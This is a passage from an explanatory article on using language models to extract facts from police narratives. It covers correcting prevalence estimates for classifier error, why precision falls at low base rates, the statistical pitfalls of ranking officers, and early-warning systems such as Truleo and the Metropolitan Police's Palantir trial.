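The raw flags suggest that 6.7% of the narratives describe the event, more than three times the true share. But an analyst who knows both error rates can work backwards. Let *θ* be the true share, *r* the recall and *f* the share of the other narratives that the software wrongly flags. The flagged share *p* is then

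$$p = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

and solving for *θ* gives

$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{r-f} = \frac{0.067-0.05}{0.90-0.05} = \frac{0.017}{0.85} = 0.02$$

The answer is exactly 2%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper.

The formula works only with totals. An analyst can use it to subtract about 490 false flags from the count, but it can't identify which flags on individual people's records are false. If an investigator has only the flags to go on, each flagged narrative still has only a 27% chance of describing the event. The narratives without a flag are much safer to rely on, since 99.8% of them don't describe the event.

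Precision also changes with the base rate, even if the software stays the same:

| Base rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

A precision figure from a test set full of knife threats won't hold for ordinary reports, where such threats are much rarer. If 2% of narratives describe a knife threat, the software can wrongly flag only about 0.2% of the others and still reach 90% precision. For rarer events, even that error rate is too high. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that at a base rate of 0.1%, wrongly flagging one item in a thousand makes about half of all flags false.

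The same thing happens with real police text. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, searched 5,018,079 Texas crash narratives for pregnant people, because crash databases have no field for pregnancy. A keyword search found 6,840 narratives. A model called Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, classified 5,333 of these as describing a pregnant person involved in the crash, and human readers who checked a sample found no false positives. The researchers then ran the same check on 499,306 random narratives that contained none of the keywords. The model flagged 45, and of the 42 that human readers judged, only 14 were right. It had wrongly flagged fewer than one in 10,000 of these narratives, but pregnancies were so rare among them that most of its flags were wrong.

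### When the correction fails

The worked example gives exactly 2% because its error rates are known exactly. A real police force has to measure those rates on narratives that people have labelled. Srbinovska and colleagues lack such a reference corpus, so they can't correct their totals this way.

A small sample may not be enough. Say people label 500 narratives that don't describe the event, and the software wrongly flags 25 of them, or 5%. The standard 95% interval for that rate runs from about 3.1% to 6.9%. The formula gives a corrected base rate of 4.1% with the lower figure and slightly below zero, which is impossible, with the higher one. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus half a percentage point would take about 7,300 such narratives.

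Rafe and Das avoided this problem by applying the formula only to the narratives with keywords, about 78% of which described a pregnancy. They used the random sample to estimate the number of missed cases separately, then added the two figures to get 5,467 crashes, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577. They write that applying the formula to all five million narratives would have been invalid because a tiny error in the false-flag rate could outweigh all the true cases.

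The error rates also have to suit every group in a comparison. Imagine that half of the 10,000 narratives come from a northern district and half from a southern one, and that the event appears in 2% of each. The northern officers write in a style that suits the software, so it wrongly flags 3% of their other narratives, against 7% in the south. An analyst who uses the average of 5% for both gets these results:

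| | North | South | Whole force |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Flagged share | 4.7% | 8.7% | 6.7% |
| Corrected with the shared 5% | −0.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% |

The total for the force is still exactly right. But the south now appears to have a serious problem, even though the districts differ only in how well the software reads their reports. Labelling a separate sample of reports from each district would fix this, but this correction gets harder as the groups get smaller, and is hardest for individual writers.

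A shared correction can even reverse a ranking. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied language models that grade other models' answers. On a set of biology questions, the graders distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for another. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates produced a confident estimate that the more accurate model was the worse one. The bias grows as *r* − *f* shrinks, so a shared correction is riskier when the software is worse at telling the two kinds of text apart.

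### Boston narratives and repeated prompts

Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2025), in *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, tested whether language models could replace some of the human reading needed for such statistics. They used 32,218 public narratives in which Boston officers described encounters with people between 2015 and 2023. The models labelled each narrative positive, inconclusive or negative for signs of each of four vulnerabilities: mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. The researchers compared GPT-4o with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. They gave all three models the instructions written for human readers, and also tried the Llama models with prompts written specially for them.

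Two people with no background in the subject labelled 500 of the narratives for comparison. They disagreed about mental ill health in 9.8% of the narratives and about substance misuse in 23.6%, and the research team settled these disagreements. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable readings of unclear text.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the researchers ran every prompt ten times. When GPT-4o answered "negative" all ten times, the human label agreed in about 99% to 100% of cases, depending on the vulnerability. These unanimous negatives covered roughly half to two-thirds of the narratives. Unanimous positives were less reliable, matching the human label 91% of the time for homelessness and 90% for substance misuse. They covered only 11.2% of the narratives for homelessness and 6% for substance misuse. Unanimous "inconclusive" labels rarely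 matched the human label more than 70% to 80% of the time.

The researchers chose extra narratives that a model had labelled positive or inconclusive, to have enough of them to study. In an ordinary batch of reports, a smaller share of narratives would actually be positive, so the precision of positive labels would probably be lower than in this test.

The researchers also tested whether a person's described sex or race changed the labels. They took 100 narratives about a single person and had GPT-4o write 15 versions of each, combining three descriptions of sex (female, male or unknown) with five of race (Black, White, Hispanic, Asian or unknown). Few of the differences across these 1,500 texts were statistically significant. The largest was a 5.4-point change in the smallest model's chance of giving a positive or inconclusive label for alcohol dependence when the person was described as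 Asian. GPT-4o was 2.8 points less likely to give such a label when the person was described as Black.

Relins and colleagues consider these effects small compared with the variation between repeated answers, and for a single label they are. But a few points can matter a great deal in a comparison between groups, as the two districts show. The researchers also warn that small effects could add up when a system runs at scale. The test changed only the words for sex and race, so error rates could still differ between groups if officers describe each group's behaviour differently.

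They conclude that language models can screen large collections, leaving people to read the unclear cases. They consider the models unsuitable for deciding individual cases without human oversight, because the labels change from one run to the next.

### Correcting the totals in a UK force

Relins and Birks then adapted the method to their 2,977 UK incident logs, which covered three months in one part of a police force. They further trained a small version of Llama 3 on 10,000 examples that GPT-4o mini had produced from the Boston narratives. After splitting long logs at 400 words, they had 3,850 pieces of text.

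For each piece, the model first quoted up to two passages that might indicate a vulnerability. If it found any, it graded the evidence as weak, moderate or strong. The researchers ran this five times for each of the four vulnerabilities, for a total of 77,000 classifications. The model couldn't consistently distinguish weak from moderate evidence, so the researchers reduced its answers to "no evidence", "uncertain" and "strong evidence".

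One person then checked the labels on 250 pieces. The reviewer agreed with more than 96% of the "no evidence" labels for every vulnerability, but with only 5 of the 50 "uncertain" labels for homelessness. The model had treated stays in hotels and hospitals, and reports of missing people, as signs that someone was homeless.

To estimate how common each vulnerability was, the researchers ran a simulation 10,000 times. Each run drew a sample from the 250 reviewed pieces, with repeats allowed, and calculated how often the reviewer had changed each label to another. It then changed the labels of all 3,850 pieces at random with those probabilities and counted the logs that still had some evidence. The researchers used the middle result as the estimate and the spread to set the interval.

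| Vulnerability | Logs with any evidence, according to the model | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4–26.7% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7–6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3–10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1–4.0% |

The model flagged 290 logs for homelessness, but the corrected estimate is 87, so at most about three in ten of the flags can be right. That is close to the precision in the invented example.

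The reviewer had rejected 43 of the 50 "uncertain" labels for homelessness, so each run of the simulation removes roughly that share of them at random. A log may keep its label in one run and lose it in the next. The random choice doesn't affect the count, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular caller is homeless.

Relins and Birks consider the corrected totals defensible but approximate, and suggest using them to plan staffing, training and work with health services. They write that nobody should trust the individual labels, and argue strongly against using those labels to flag or prioritise cases.

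Their own review suggests that some individual labels are better than that. The reviewer confirmed all 57 "strong evidence" labels for mental ill health and all 29 for homelessness, but only 16 of the 34 for substance misuse. A force might reasonably trust some kinds of label more than others. But even 57 correct labels out of 57 are compatible with an error rate of about 6%. The reviewer was also judging the model's labels instead of labelling the text independently.

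The researchers also hope that the method will allow comparisons between forces, but these would require a separate human review in each force. The chance that a flag is wrong depends on how common the flagged fact is in a force's logs, so rejection rates measured in one force might not apply to another, even if the software performed equally well on both sets of logs.

### Correct readings of incomplete reports

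These corrections compare the software with people who read the same text, so they correct only for misreading, whether from an unclear pronoun, an abbreviation or a poor guess. The comparison won't reveal what the officer left out or got wrong. If officers mention only half of all knife threats, a perfectly corrected rate of 2% in the narratives means a true rate of 4%.

In the Texas study, Jev found 99.9% of the pregnancies described in the narratives with keywords. But by Rafe and Das's estimate from birth statistics, the narratives mentioned the pregnancies of only about 3% of the pregnant drivers who had been in crashes. That estimate is rough because it assumes that pregnant women are as likely to be in a crash as other women their age. Even so, a driver whose report doesn't mention a pregnancy is almost as likely to be pregnant as a driver about whom nothing is known.

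The missing cases also aren't a random selection. The odds that a report documented a pregnant driver were 21.7 times as high if it also recorded the driver as injured, probably because officers mention pregnancy when it affects what happens at the scene. This can distort statistics too. In the raw data, the odds that a crash was serious or fatal were 1.62 times as high when a pregnancy was documented. When the researchers tried different assumptions about how often officers mention pregnancy in serious and minor crashes, that ratio ranged from 0.03 to 88, so they draw no conclusion about whether pregnancy and crash severity are related. Their total of 5,467 is a sound count of crashes in which an officer wrote about a pregnancy, but it is a very poor measure of how many crashes involved one.

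Structured fields don't necessarily fill the gaps. In the UK logs, control-room staff had marked 358 incidents as involving mental ill health, but the model found no evidence of it in the text of 121 of them. Some of the marks may have come from earlier incidents or other police systems. Another 220 logs had no mark, although the model labelled them as strong evidence of mental ill health. Relins and Birks think this may be because busy staff use the marks inconsistently.

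Güss and colleagues met similar problems when they collected police reports for a study of gun violence in the United States. They requested 320 reports and received 95. Most ran from 3 to 182 pages, and the amount of detail varied between departments and between officers in the same department. One officer reported not interviewing the victims, the witnesses or the suspect. Another report included the phrase "no cooperating witnesses" with no explanation of whether the witnesses were afraid, in shock or distrustful of the police.

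Their article also cites comparisons of police reports with other sources. In a Dutch study, 18% of survey answers about being a victim of crime were inconsistent with the police reports, though this alone doesn't show which version was wrong. In a Hong Kong study, police reports of road injuries often overstated their severity compared with hospital records. The article is a short account of one project, so it can't establish how common such problems are. Güss and colleagues found the reports useful for information about victims, witnesses, the scene and the shooting itself, but much less useful for information about the suspect. That is a serious weakness if extracted facts are used to make decisions about suspects.

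Officers can also misremember what they did. In *Body-Worn Cameras Improve Law Enforcement Officer Report Writing Accuracy*, Dawes, Heegaard and colleagues had 11 officers take part in several scenarios and write a use-of-force report about one of them from memory. The officers then watched their own body-camera video and corrected their reports. The first versions contained an average of 2.6 minor errors and 5.4 moderate ones. Eleven officers are too few to give a general error rate, and real incidents may produce more mistakes or fewer. But software that read those first versions perfectly would have copied the errors into a database, and a reviewer who compared each entry with its linked sentence would have found a match.

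## What goes wrong when officers are ranked on extracted facts?

If a police force ranks officers by their total uses of force for the year, the officer at the top may be no more forceful than anyone else, because some officers work in more violent places than others and some have an unlucky year. These problems would remain even if software read every report correctly and credited every action to the right officer. Real software also finds more in some officers' reports than in others', and officers who know what it counts can change what they write.

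### Shift, district and assignment

An officer who works Saturday nights near a row of bars will respond to more fights than a colleague who takes burglary reports on weekday mornings. Ranking officers by raw totals counts those fights against the night officer.

*MetricsVis* (Zhao, Karimzadeh and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool for comparing officers that the researchers designed with two medium-sized police agencies. The tool uses dispatch and crime records, not report narratives. Each officer's score is the sum of the incidents they handled, weighted by the seriousness of the offence. The weights come from a survey of police officers and citizens.

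The chief of one agency tried ranking officers this way, using five months of records from 2017. His department rated officers by their supervisors' scores, which the paper calls time-consuming and possibly biased, and he wanted to know whether data could do better. The officer at the top of the first ranking wasn't the one the command staff considered best. When the chief removed calls that hadn't led to a crime report, some officers he thought well of moved up. He then removed every incident that a dispatcher had sent an officer to, leaving only those that officers had initiated themselves. This last ranking matched the command staff's opinion.

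Zhao and colleagues treat the match between the list and the staff's opinions as confirmation that the metrics work, but it is weak confirmation because the chief kept changing the filters until the two agreed. He had turned to data because supervisors' opinions might be biased, yet he relied on such opinions to choose the data. The severity weights mattered much less than the filters. Citizens rated every offence as more serious than officers did, but using the citizens' weights didn't affect the overall performance rating.

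The last filter also favoured some shifts over others. A crime analyst at the agency explained that dispatched calls take up much of the day officers' time, so night officers often start more incidents themselves. The night and day shifts also differed sharply in drug and drink-driving cases, and the districts differed even in dispatched incidents. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn against giving officers low scores because they work in a quiet area or at a quiet time. But the agency didn't log how many hours officers worked per shift, so the tool couldn't fully adjust for these differences. Zhao and colleagues say the tool isn't for deciding who is the best officer, but commanders had already used it in four quarterly performance reviews.

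Dividing each total by the number of stops or reports to adjust for workload can mislead, because officers partly control that number too. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) points out that New York's stop records include only the encounters that an officer escalated to a stop. Suppose Park and Lee, the two invented officers from the takedown report, each use force ten times in a year. Park stops 100 people. Lee stops 100 similar people and another 100 for weak reasons, and uses no force in those extra stops. Park's rate is 10% and Lee's is 5%, so Lee looks twice as restrained because of 100 stops that perhaps shouldn't have happened.

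### The same events in more words

Now suppose Park and Lee work the same shift and each use force 20 times, in identical ways. The software finds 90% of the events in Park's reports and 60% of those in Lee's, so it counts 18 for Park and 12 for Lee. Park seems to use force 50% more often than Lee, but the only difference is that she writes "I took him to the ground and handcuffed him", while Lee writes "S was detained after a struggle". If the department were counting something desirable, such as attempts to calm people down, the same gap would make Park look better than Lee.

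Those two recall figures are invented, but Srbinovska and colleagues say that narratives vary in completeness, wording and style. In their burglary reports, a few verbs, such as "burglarize", "enter" and "break", appear often, and many others appear rarely. Their software groups verbs by meaning, which should reduce the effect of word choice but not of missing detail.

Assignment also affects the amount of text. The average Rochester robbery narrative has 427 words and the average larceny narrative 170, so an officer who moves from larcenies to robberies gives the software much more to search. More words can also inflate a total, because the software treats each verb as a possible event. "Grabbed, pulled and pinned" could produce three events where "restrained" produces one, unless a later step merges them.

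In principle, an analyst could correct each count by dividing it by the software's recall on that officer's reports, so that 18 divided by 0.9 and 12 divided by 0.6 both give 20. But to learn that recall on Lee's reports is 60%, someone has to read them and find the events that the software missed. Anyone who reads them all has the true total and no longer needs the software's count. Reading a sample takes less time but gives an imprecise estimate. If a reader finds ten of Lee's events and the software caught six of them, the standard 95% interval for recall runs from about 26% to 88%, which puts the corrected total between about 14 and 46.

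### Two hundred identical officers

Take 200 officers who work in the same conditions, write in the same way, and average five uses of force a year. If the events occur independently and at a constant rate, the number in one year follows a Poisson distribution:

$$P(k) = \frac{5^k e^{-5}}{k!}$$

Here *P*(*k*) is the probability that an officer has exactly *k* events. The chance of having none is 0.7%, and the chance of having 12 or more is 0.5%. Among 200 officers, about one will have no events and about one will have 12 or more. About six will have at least ten, twice the average. Extreme years are more common in practice than this calculation predicts, because one brawl can lead to several uses of force.

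Percentages vary in the same way. *League tables* (2025) simulates 15 practitioners who all have the same true success rate, 55%, and between 19 and 47 cases each. Their observed rates run from 42% to 79%, so a list of them looks like a clear ranking from best to worst.

Chance can also cause a department to miss officers who really are different. If a department flags officers who reach 12 uses of force in a year, it will flag an officer with a true average of ten, double everyone else's, in only about 30% of years.

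If the department sends the officer with the most events this year on a training course, that officer's total will probably fall next year even if the course is useless, because an ordinary officer who had 12 events by chance can still expect about five. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) warn that low-ranked schools and hospitals can seem to improve for the same reason. They also discuss New York State's published death rates for heart surgeons, where 46% of the surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other in one year. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter consider such movement inevitable when people perform about equally well, though critics took it as a sign of poor adjustment for patients' illnesses.

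### What people record when someone is counting

Four Connecticut state troopers created hundreds of fake traffic tickets to boost their productivity figures, according to The Independent. Internal affairs investigations led to suspensions of ten days for one trooper and two days for another, and the other two retired before the investigations ended. The case prompted an audit, in which University of Connecticut analysts compared tickets police had reported to a racial profiling board with those in the court system. The analysts found mismatches and concluded with high confidence that at least 25,966 records were false.

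An independent investigation later cleared most of the troopers whom the audit had identified. It found that 74 of 81 active officers were unlikely to have engaged in intentional misconduct, and it criticised the force's training and data entry, according to CT Examiner's *Report Largely Clears State Police of Falsifying Traffic Stop Data* (2024). News 12 Connecticut's *‘Witch hunt.’ Investigation clears most state troopers of writing false tickets* explains that some of the stops had led to local or non-moving tickets that never enter the central database. One trooper, however, may have recorded verbal warnings as tickets to look more productive to his supervisors. Mismatched records were therefore a poor way to identify the officers who do falsify records to improve their figures.

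The New York surgeons could improve their scores by reporting that their patients were sicker, even if just as many died. The state based each surgeon's expected number of deaths on the condition of their patients, so a surgeon with sicker patients could lose more of them and still score well. After the programme began, the share of patients with reported heart failure rose from 1.7% in 1989 to 7.6% in 1991. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter call this an obvious example of gaming, although more careful recording may explain part of the rise.

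A police narrative gives its writer more freedom than a medical code does. If a department adjusts its rankings for how much people resist, an officer can add "S actively resisted" to every report. An officer can also give less detail, or write "S was taken to the ground" so that the software can't tell who used force. Neither of these requires lying, but both would make reports less useful to the prosecutors and supervisors who rely on them.

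This is a prediction, since the tickets and the heart-failure figures were coded entries, not prose. The evidence on rankings in general is also thin. In *Measuring success*, Foley and Goldstein (2012) reviewed league tables in policing and education and found little good evidence about them.

### Comparing officers with similar colleagues

Statisticians can correct for much of the effect of exposure and chance on rankings. *Doubly Robust Internal Benchmarking and False Discovery Rates for Detecting Racial Bias* (Ridgeway and MacDonald, 2009) combines three techniques to flag officers whose stops may show racial bias. Statisticians could apply the same techniques to any fact that a department counts.

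Propensity score weighting builds a comparison group for each officer. For every report in the department, a model estimates the probability *p* that Park wrote it, given its time, place and type of incident. Each report by a colleague then gets the weight

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If Park writes a fifth of the reports from Saturday nights downtown, each of her colleagues' reports from those nights gets a weight of 0.25. If she writes one in a hundred of the Tuesday-morning reports, each of her colleagues' reports from those mornings gets about 0.01. The weighted reports then have roughly the same mix of times, places and incidents as her own.

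Say that 80% of Park's reports come from night shifts, and that her colleagues use force in 10% of their night reports and 2% of their day reports. Her benchmark is

$$0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 2\% = 8.4\%$$

In a department where only 30% of reports come from night shifts, 4.4% of all reports involve force. If 9% of Park's reports involve force, her rate is about twice the department's but about the same as that of colleagues in her position.

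Doubly robust estimation adds a second model, which predicts the outcome directly from the same conditions. The comparison is then sound if either the weights or the second model is right. This helps if one model is badly built, but it can't correct for a condition that nobody recorded. For example, if a sergeant sends Park to the calls most likely to turn violent, adjusting for time and place won't account for that. Specialists may have no comparable colleagues. In the MetricsVis data, three officers handled more than a fifth of 383 drug cases. And if everyone on the night shift uses too much force, the benchmark will be high and nobody will stand out.

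The third technique controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. A test that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary officers would flag about ten of 200 identical ones. A common way to prevent this is to calculate, for each officer, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme, and to sort these probabilities from smallest to largest. The department then flags the first *k* officers, where *k* is the largest number for which

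$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

Here *p*<sub>(*k*)</sub> is the *k*-th smallest probability, *m* is the number of officers, and *q* is the share of false flags the department will tolerate. With 200 officers and *q* at 10%, if only one officer stands out, that officer is flagged only if their probability is at most 0.0005. The officer with 12 events has a probability of about 0.005, so they are not flagged. They would need 15 events to be flagged.

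Neither the benchmark nor the stricter test accounts for writing style. Over one year, two identical officers would show a gap as large as 18 to 12 by chance about a third of the time. If Park and Lee keep their writing habits for five years, the counts will be about 90 and 60, a gap that chance would produce less than 2% of the time. The test would then correctly rule out chance, but the gap would still come from how the two officers write, so the extra data would make the false conclusion look firmer.

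### Ranges instead of exact ranks

A department that still wants a ranking can at least show how uncertain each position is. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter simulate thousands of sets of true rates that would fit the data, rank the institutions in each set, and report the range that contains an institution's rank 95% of the time. When they applied this to 17 of the New York surgeons, only five clearly belonged in the upper or lower half of the list. In a sample of 75 English schools and colleges, about two-thirds of all pairs were too close to separate, even after adjusting for students' earlier exam results.

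Ranges for ranks can also come from comparing each officer with every colleague. Suppose that, among *K* officers, *a* colleagues have clearly lower rates than Park and *b* have clearly higher ones. Her rank, counting from the lowest rate, then lies between

$$1 + a \quad \text{and} \quad K - b$$

If 30 of 200 officers are clearly lower than Park and 20 are clearly higher, Park's rank is between 31st and 180th, counting from the lowest. If all 200 officers were identical, the data could only place nearly every officer between 1st and 200th.

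The range also has to suit how people will use the list. *csranks* (2024), which describes software for these calculations, ranks countries by their pupils' mathematics scores and puts the United Kingdom anywhere from 7th to 23rd. That range is for someone who was interested in the United Kingdom from the start. A police chief is more likely to look at the whole list and pick the officer at the top, which requires ranges that hold for everyone at once, and these are usually wider. Ranges tend to be narrower at the ends of the list, which is encouraging for anyone who only wants to find extreme cases. Mexico and Chile, which are at the ends, could each occupy only two positions.

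Chandra and Xie (2025), in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*, explain why ordinary formulas for uncertainty fail for ranks. Ranks are whole numbers, and when true rates are close together, a tiny change in one can move someone several places. Their method handles small samples and closely spaced rates by simulating the random noise behind the data. It needs a description of that noise, however, and if the description leaves out the software's trouble reading Lee's prose, the method will give a precise range for the wrong quantity.

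A department could also use broad grades instead of exact ranks. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) graded 97 American employers on racial bias, using a large experiment with job applications. Its four grades limited the chance of putting a random pair of employers in the wrong order to 5%, and still explained nearly half of the variation between firms. Broad grades make it less likely that a small difference will count against an officer, though officers just either side of a boundary will still be treated differently.

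Small samples need particular care. Marshall and Spiegelhalter, in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, warn that comparisons can unfairly penalise or credit institutions with few cases. A new or part-time officer is in the same position. The usual remedy, called shrinkage, pulls each officer's rate towards the average, and pulls harder when there is less data:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{own rate} + (1-w) \times \text{average}, \qquad w = \frac{V}{V + 5/t}$$

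Here *t* is the number of years of records, 5 is the average yearly count, and *V* is the variance of the officers' true rates. If those rates have a standard deviation of 2, *V* is 4, and an officer who records 12 events a year gets these estimates:

| Period | Events recorded | Weight on the officer's own rate | Estimated yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 6 | 0.29 | 7.0 |
| One year | 12 | 0.44 | 8.1 |
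| Three years | 36 | 0.71 | 9.9 |

Shrinkage protects a recruit who has had six unlucky months, but for the same reason it delays the discovery of one who really is too forceful. It makes individual estimates more accurate on the whole, but it also brings them closer together, which makes the ranks less certain. When Goldstein and Spiegelhalter used it on the 17 surgeons, they could confidently place only two in one half of the list, instead of five. Shrinkage doesn't remove differences in exposure unless the average comes from officers in similar conditions. Nor does it remove differences in how officers write their reports, which an analyst who estimates *V* from the software's counts will mistake for differences in conduct.

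None of these methods stops officers from changing what they write, and benchmarking may encourage it. Officers who know which conditions the department adjusts for have a reason to report those conditions more often, as the surgeons may have done with heart failure.

### The case for comparing officers anyway

A department that doesn't count facts from reports still judges its officers, usually through supervisors. Zhao and colleagues note that supervisors apply different standards, which makes it hard to compare officers across teams, and the police chief they quote welcomed an alternative to "subjective, best guess, practices". A supervisor sees only some of an officer's work and may like or dislike the officer. Counts from thousands of reports can draw attention to an officer whom a friendly sergeant has protected, or show that an officer with a bad reputation has an ordinary record.

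Waiting for several years of data also makes real outliers much easier to find. Suppose ten of the 200 officers average ten uses of force a year and the other 190 average five. With a limit of 12 events in one year, the department flags about three of the ten and one of the 190. With a limit of 26 events in three years, it flags about eight of the ten and still about one of the 190. A department would be wrong to ignore a list this accurate.

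But persistence rules out only chance. An officer who works the night shift or writes full reports for three years is also a persistent outlier. Benchmarking can account for the shift if it compares the officer with colleagues who work in similar conditions. Someone has to read the reports to find out whether the difference comes from how the officer writes.

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter would use rankings in this way, to pick out extreme cases for further study rather than as a final judgement. But if Park is at the top of the list, a reviewer would naturally open her file and check the 18 uses of force that the software found. All 18 are real, and each has a sentence to support it, so the reviewer confirms the flag. The mistake is in Lee's file, where the software missed eight uses of force, and nobody has a reason to open that file. A reviewer can catch this error only by also reading reports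 from officers whom the software didn't flag.

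## What happened when police forces scored or flagged their own officers?

Police forces had software to flag officers long before software could extract facts from written reports. Most of it uses structured fields, such as the number of complaints or sick days, so it can't misread a pronoun or lose track of a placeholder. But it shares the other problems of ranking officers. Their duties differ, some are unlucky, and reviewers look mainly at the people on the list. Experience with these systems is therefore the closest thing to a trial of how a force might use extracted facts.

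| Case | What the software reads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Early intervention systems, United States | Personnel, complaint, dispatch and arrest records | A list of officers at risk of an incident |
| Truleo, United States | Officers' speech, transcribed from body cameras | A score for professionalism |
| Metropolitan Police with Palantir, London | Shift, absence and complaint records, work phones and other staff data | Patterns to investigate and, according to press reports, a risk score |
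| Police Records Access Project, California | Files on misconduct and serious uses of force | A database that anyone can search |

Only the California project extracts facts from written case files, and it is also the only one that doesn't score or flag anybody.

### Predicting who will have an incident

An early intervention system is a police database that flags officers who may be at risk of misconduct or another harmful incident. Older systems use fixed limits, so a department might flag any officer with three complaints in six months, whatever their shift or district.

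In 2016 Samuel Carton and colleagues, working with the Charlotte-Mecklenburg police in North Carolina, replaced such limits with a machine-learning model that predicted which officers would have an adverse incident within a year. The model used 432 features, which are measurable facts about each officer and their work. To train such a model, researchers choose a past date and calculate every feature from records made before it. The model learns which combinations of features tended to precede an incident in the following year, and the researchers then test it on a later period. Compared with the department's existing system, the new model found about 12% more of the officers who went on to have an incident and raised about 32% fewer false alarms.

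That comparison shows that the old limits were poor, but not how far a department can trust the new list. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes a toolkit for auditing such models. It points out that a public agency can usually act on only a small number of people, so the useful measure is precision among those at the top of the list, not accuracy over everyone. In the audit, 28 of the 100 officers ranked highest by the selected police model had an incident, a precision of 0.28.

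If 3% of all officers had an incident, a random choice of 100 would include about three of them, so the model, which found 28, would be doing roughly nine times better. Whether that is good enough depends on how the list is used. Offering all 100 officers extra training would waste effort on the 72 who had no incident but do them little harm, while blocking all 100 from promotion would treat those 72 unfairly. Saleiro and colleagues advise agencies to worry most about false positives when an intervention could hurt people, and about missed cases when it is meant to help them.

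The toolkit also compares errors between groups of people, and the answer can depend on which error an auditor chooses. Here is an invented example with the same 100 flags and 72 mistakes:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who had no incident | 1,500 | 500 |
| Officers flagged | 60 | 40 |
| Officers wrongly flagged | 42 | 30 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 70% | 75% |
| Wrong flags as a share of officers with no incident | 2.8% | 6.0% |

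One rule that Saleiro and colleagues mention accepts a ratio between groups of 0.8 to 1.25. The list passes on the share of flags that are wrong, with a ratio of 1.07, but fails badly on the risk that an officer who has done nothing is flagged, which is more than twice as high in group B. When groups differ in how often they have incidents, a model generally can't equalise every kind of error, so somebody has to decide which kind matters more.

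All these figures also depend on the department's records being accurate. If investigators have been more willing to uphold complaints against some officers than others, a model will learn to predict the investigators' habits along with the officers' conduct.

These systems are now a decade old, and later research supports part of the case for them. *Predicting Police Misconduct*, a 2024 study of Chicago records by Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, found that misconduct is partly predictable and that the predicted risk isn't just a measure of how active an officer is, which answers some of the worry about flagging busy officers. It also found that simply counting past complaints works, though less well than machine learning. A department that wants to offer help early may therefore not need 432 features or any extracted facts.

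Predicting incidents doesn't prevent them, and acting on a list of flagged officers makes the list harder to evaluate. If training stops a flagged officer from using excessive force, the officer's record will show no incident, just as it would if the flag had been a false alarm. A department can tell these cases apart only by comparing flagged officers who received the training with similar flagged officers who didn't.

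### Scoring what officers say on camera

Body cameras record far more than supervisors can watch. Truleo, an American company, sells software that transcribes the audio, picks out the officer's speech, and sorts it into categories. Explaining the reason for a stop or saying "thank you" counts as professional, while insults and threats count against the officer. The software then combines these results into a score for the encounter.

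A camera captures words that an officer might leave out of a report. But the software has to work out who is speaking, just as a reader of "He was taken to the ground" has to work out who did it. If the software attributes a bystander's insult to the officer, the score is wrong even if every word in the transcript is right. An officer could also lose points for quoting a suspect's threat when briefing a colleague. And because the score covers only language, it can miss an unlawful search if the officer is polite.

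A study of the software in Aurora, Colorado, and Richland County, South Carolina, reported a 57% fall in unprofessional language in Aurora. That percentage doesn't show how common the language was before the fall, which could have been from ten encounters in a hundred to about four, or from ten in a thousand to about four. Officers who know what the software detects can also learn to avoid certain words without treating anybody better. To rule that out, a department would need a measure that doesn't come from the software, such as complaints or interviews with people officers stopped.

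Seattle and Vallejo, California, cancelled their use of Truleo after police unions objected. The cancellations show that a department can lose a tool over how officers are treated before anyone has established whether the tool works. They are not evidence that the scores were inaccurate.

### Ninety sources of data on London's police

The largest recent case is London's Metropolitan Police (the Met). In October 2025 a BBC documentary exposed serious failings in the force's culture, and the commissioner promised to use data to spot problem behaviour. Deputy commissioner Jukes wrote in a letter, *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement* (2026), that the Met had tried several times to join up its separate staff records and failed. This time the Met hired Palantir, an American data-analytics company, for a trial of Palantir's Foundry software.

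Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* describes this trial's impact assessment, a document that British public bodies write before processing risky personal data. The trial covers more than 50,000 current employees and some former ones. The force planned to calculate about 90 metrics from 90 sources of data, including sickness absence and the system that holds complaints, conduct allegations and grievances. The force's public examples are shift records, attendance, overtime and work phones. They do not include the narratives that officers write about incidents.

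Police Professional's *MPS confirms the use of AI to spot potential misconduct* (2026) reported in February that the Metropolitan Police's AI system gives each officer a risk score and refers those above a threshold to the Directorate of Professional Standards, the department that investigates officers. Its inputs reportedly include changes in an officer's finances and large numbers of public complaints, even if none were upheld. The force's own account, published in April, describes patterns instead of a score. One example is an officer who rarely comes to work and has declared a second job.

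The Met justifies using such data by citing evidence that high sickness, absence or overtime correlates with poor standards. Such a correlation can be real and still be weak evidence about any one officer. Suppose 1% of all officers have committed serious misconduct, compared with 2% of those with unusual overtime. The rate is twice as high in the second group, but 98 of every 100 officers flagged for overtime have not committed serious misconduct.

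### One week in April

The Met used the software for a week of investigations and then announced these results:

| Subject | Outcome at the end of the week |
|---|---|
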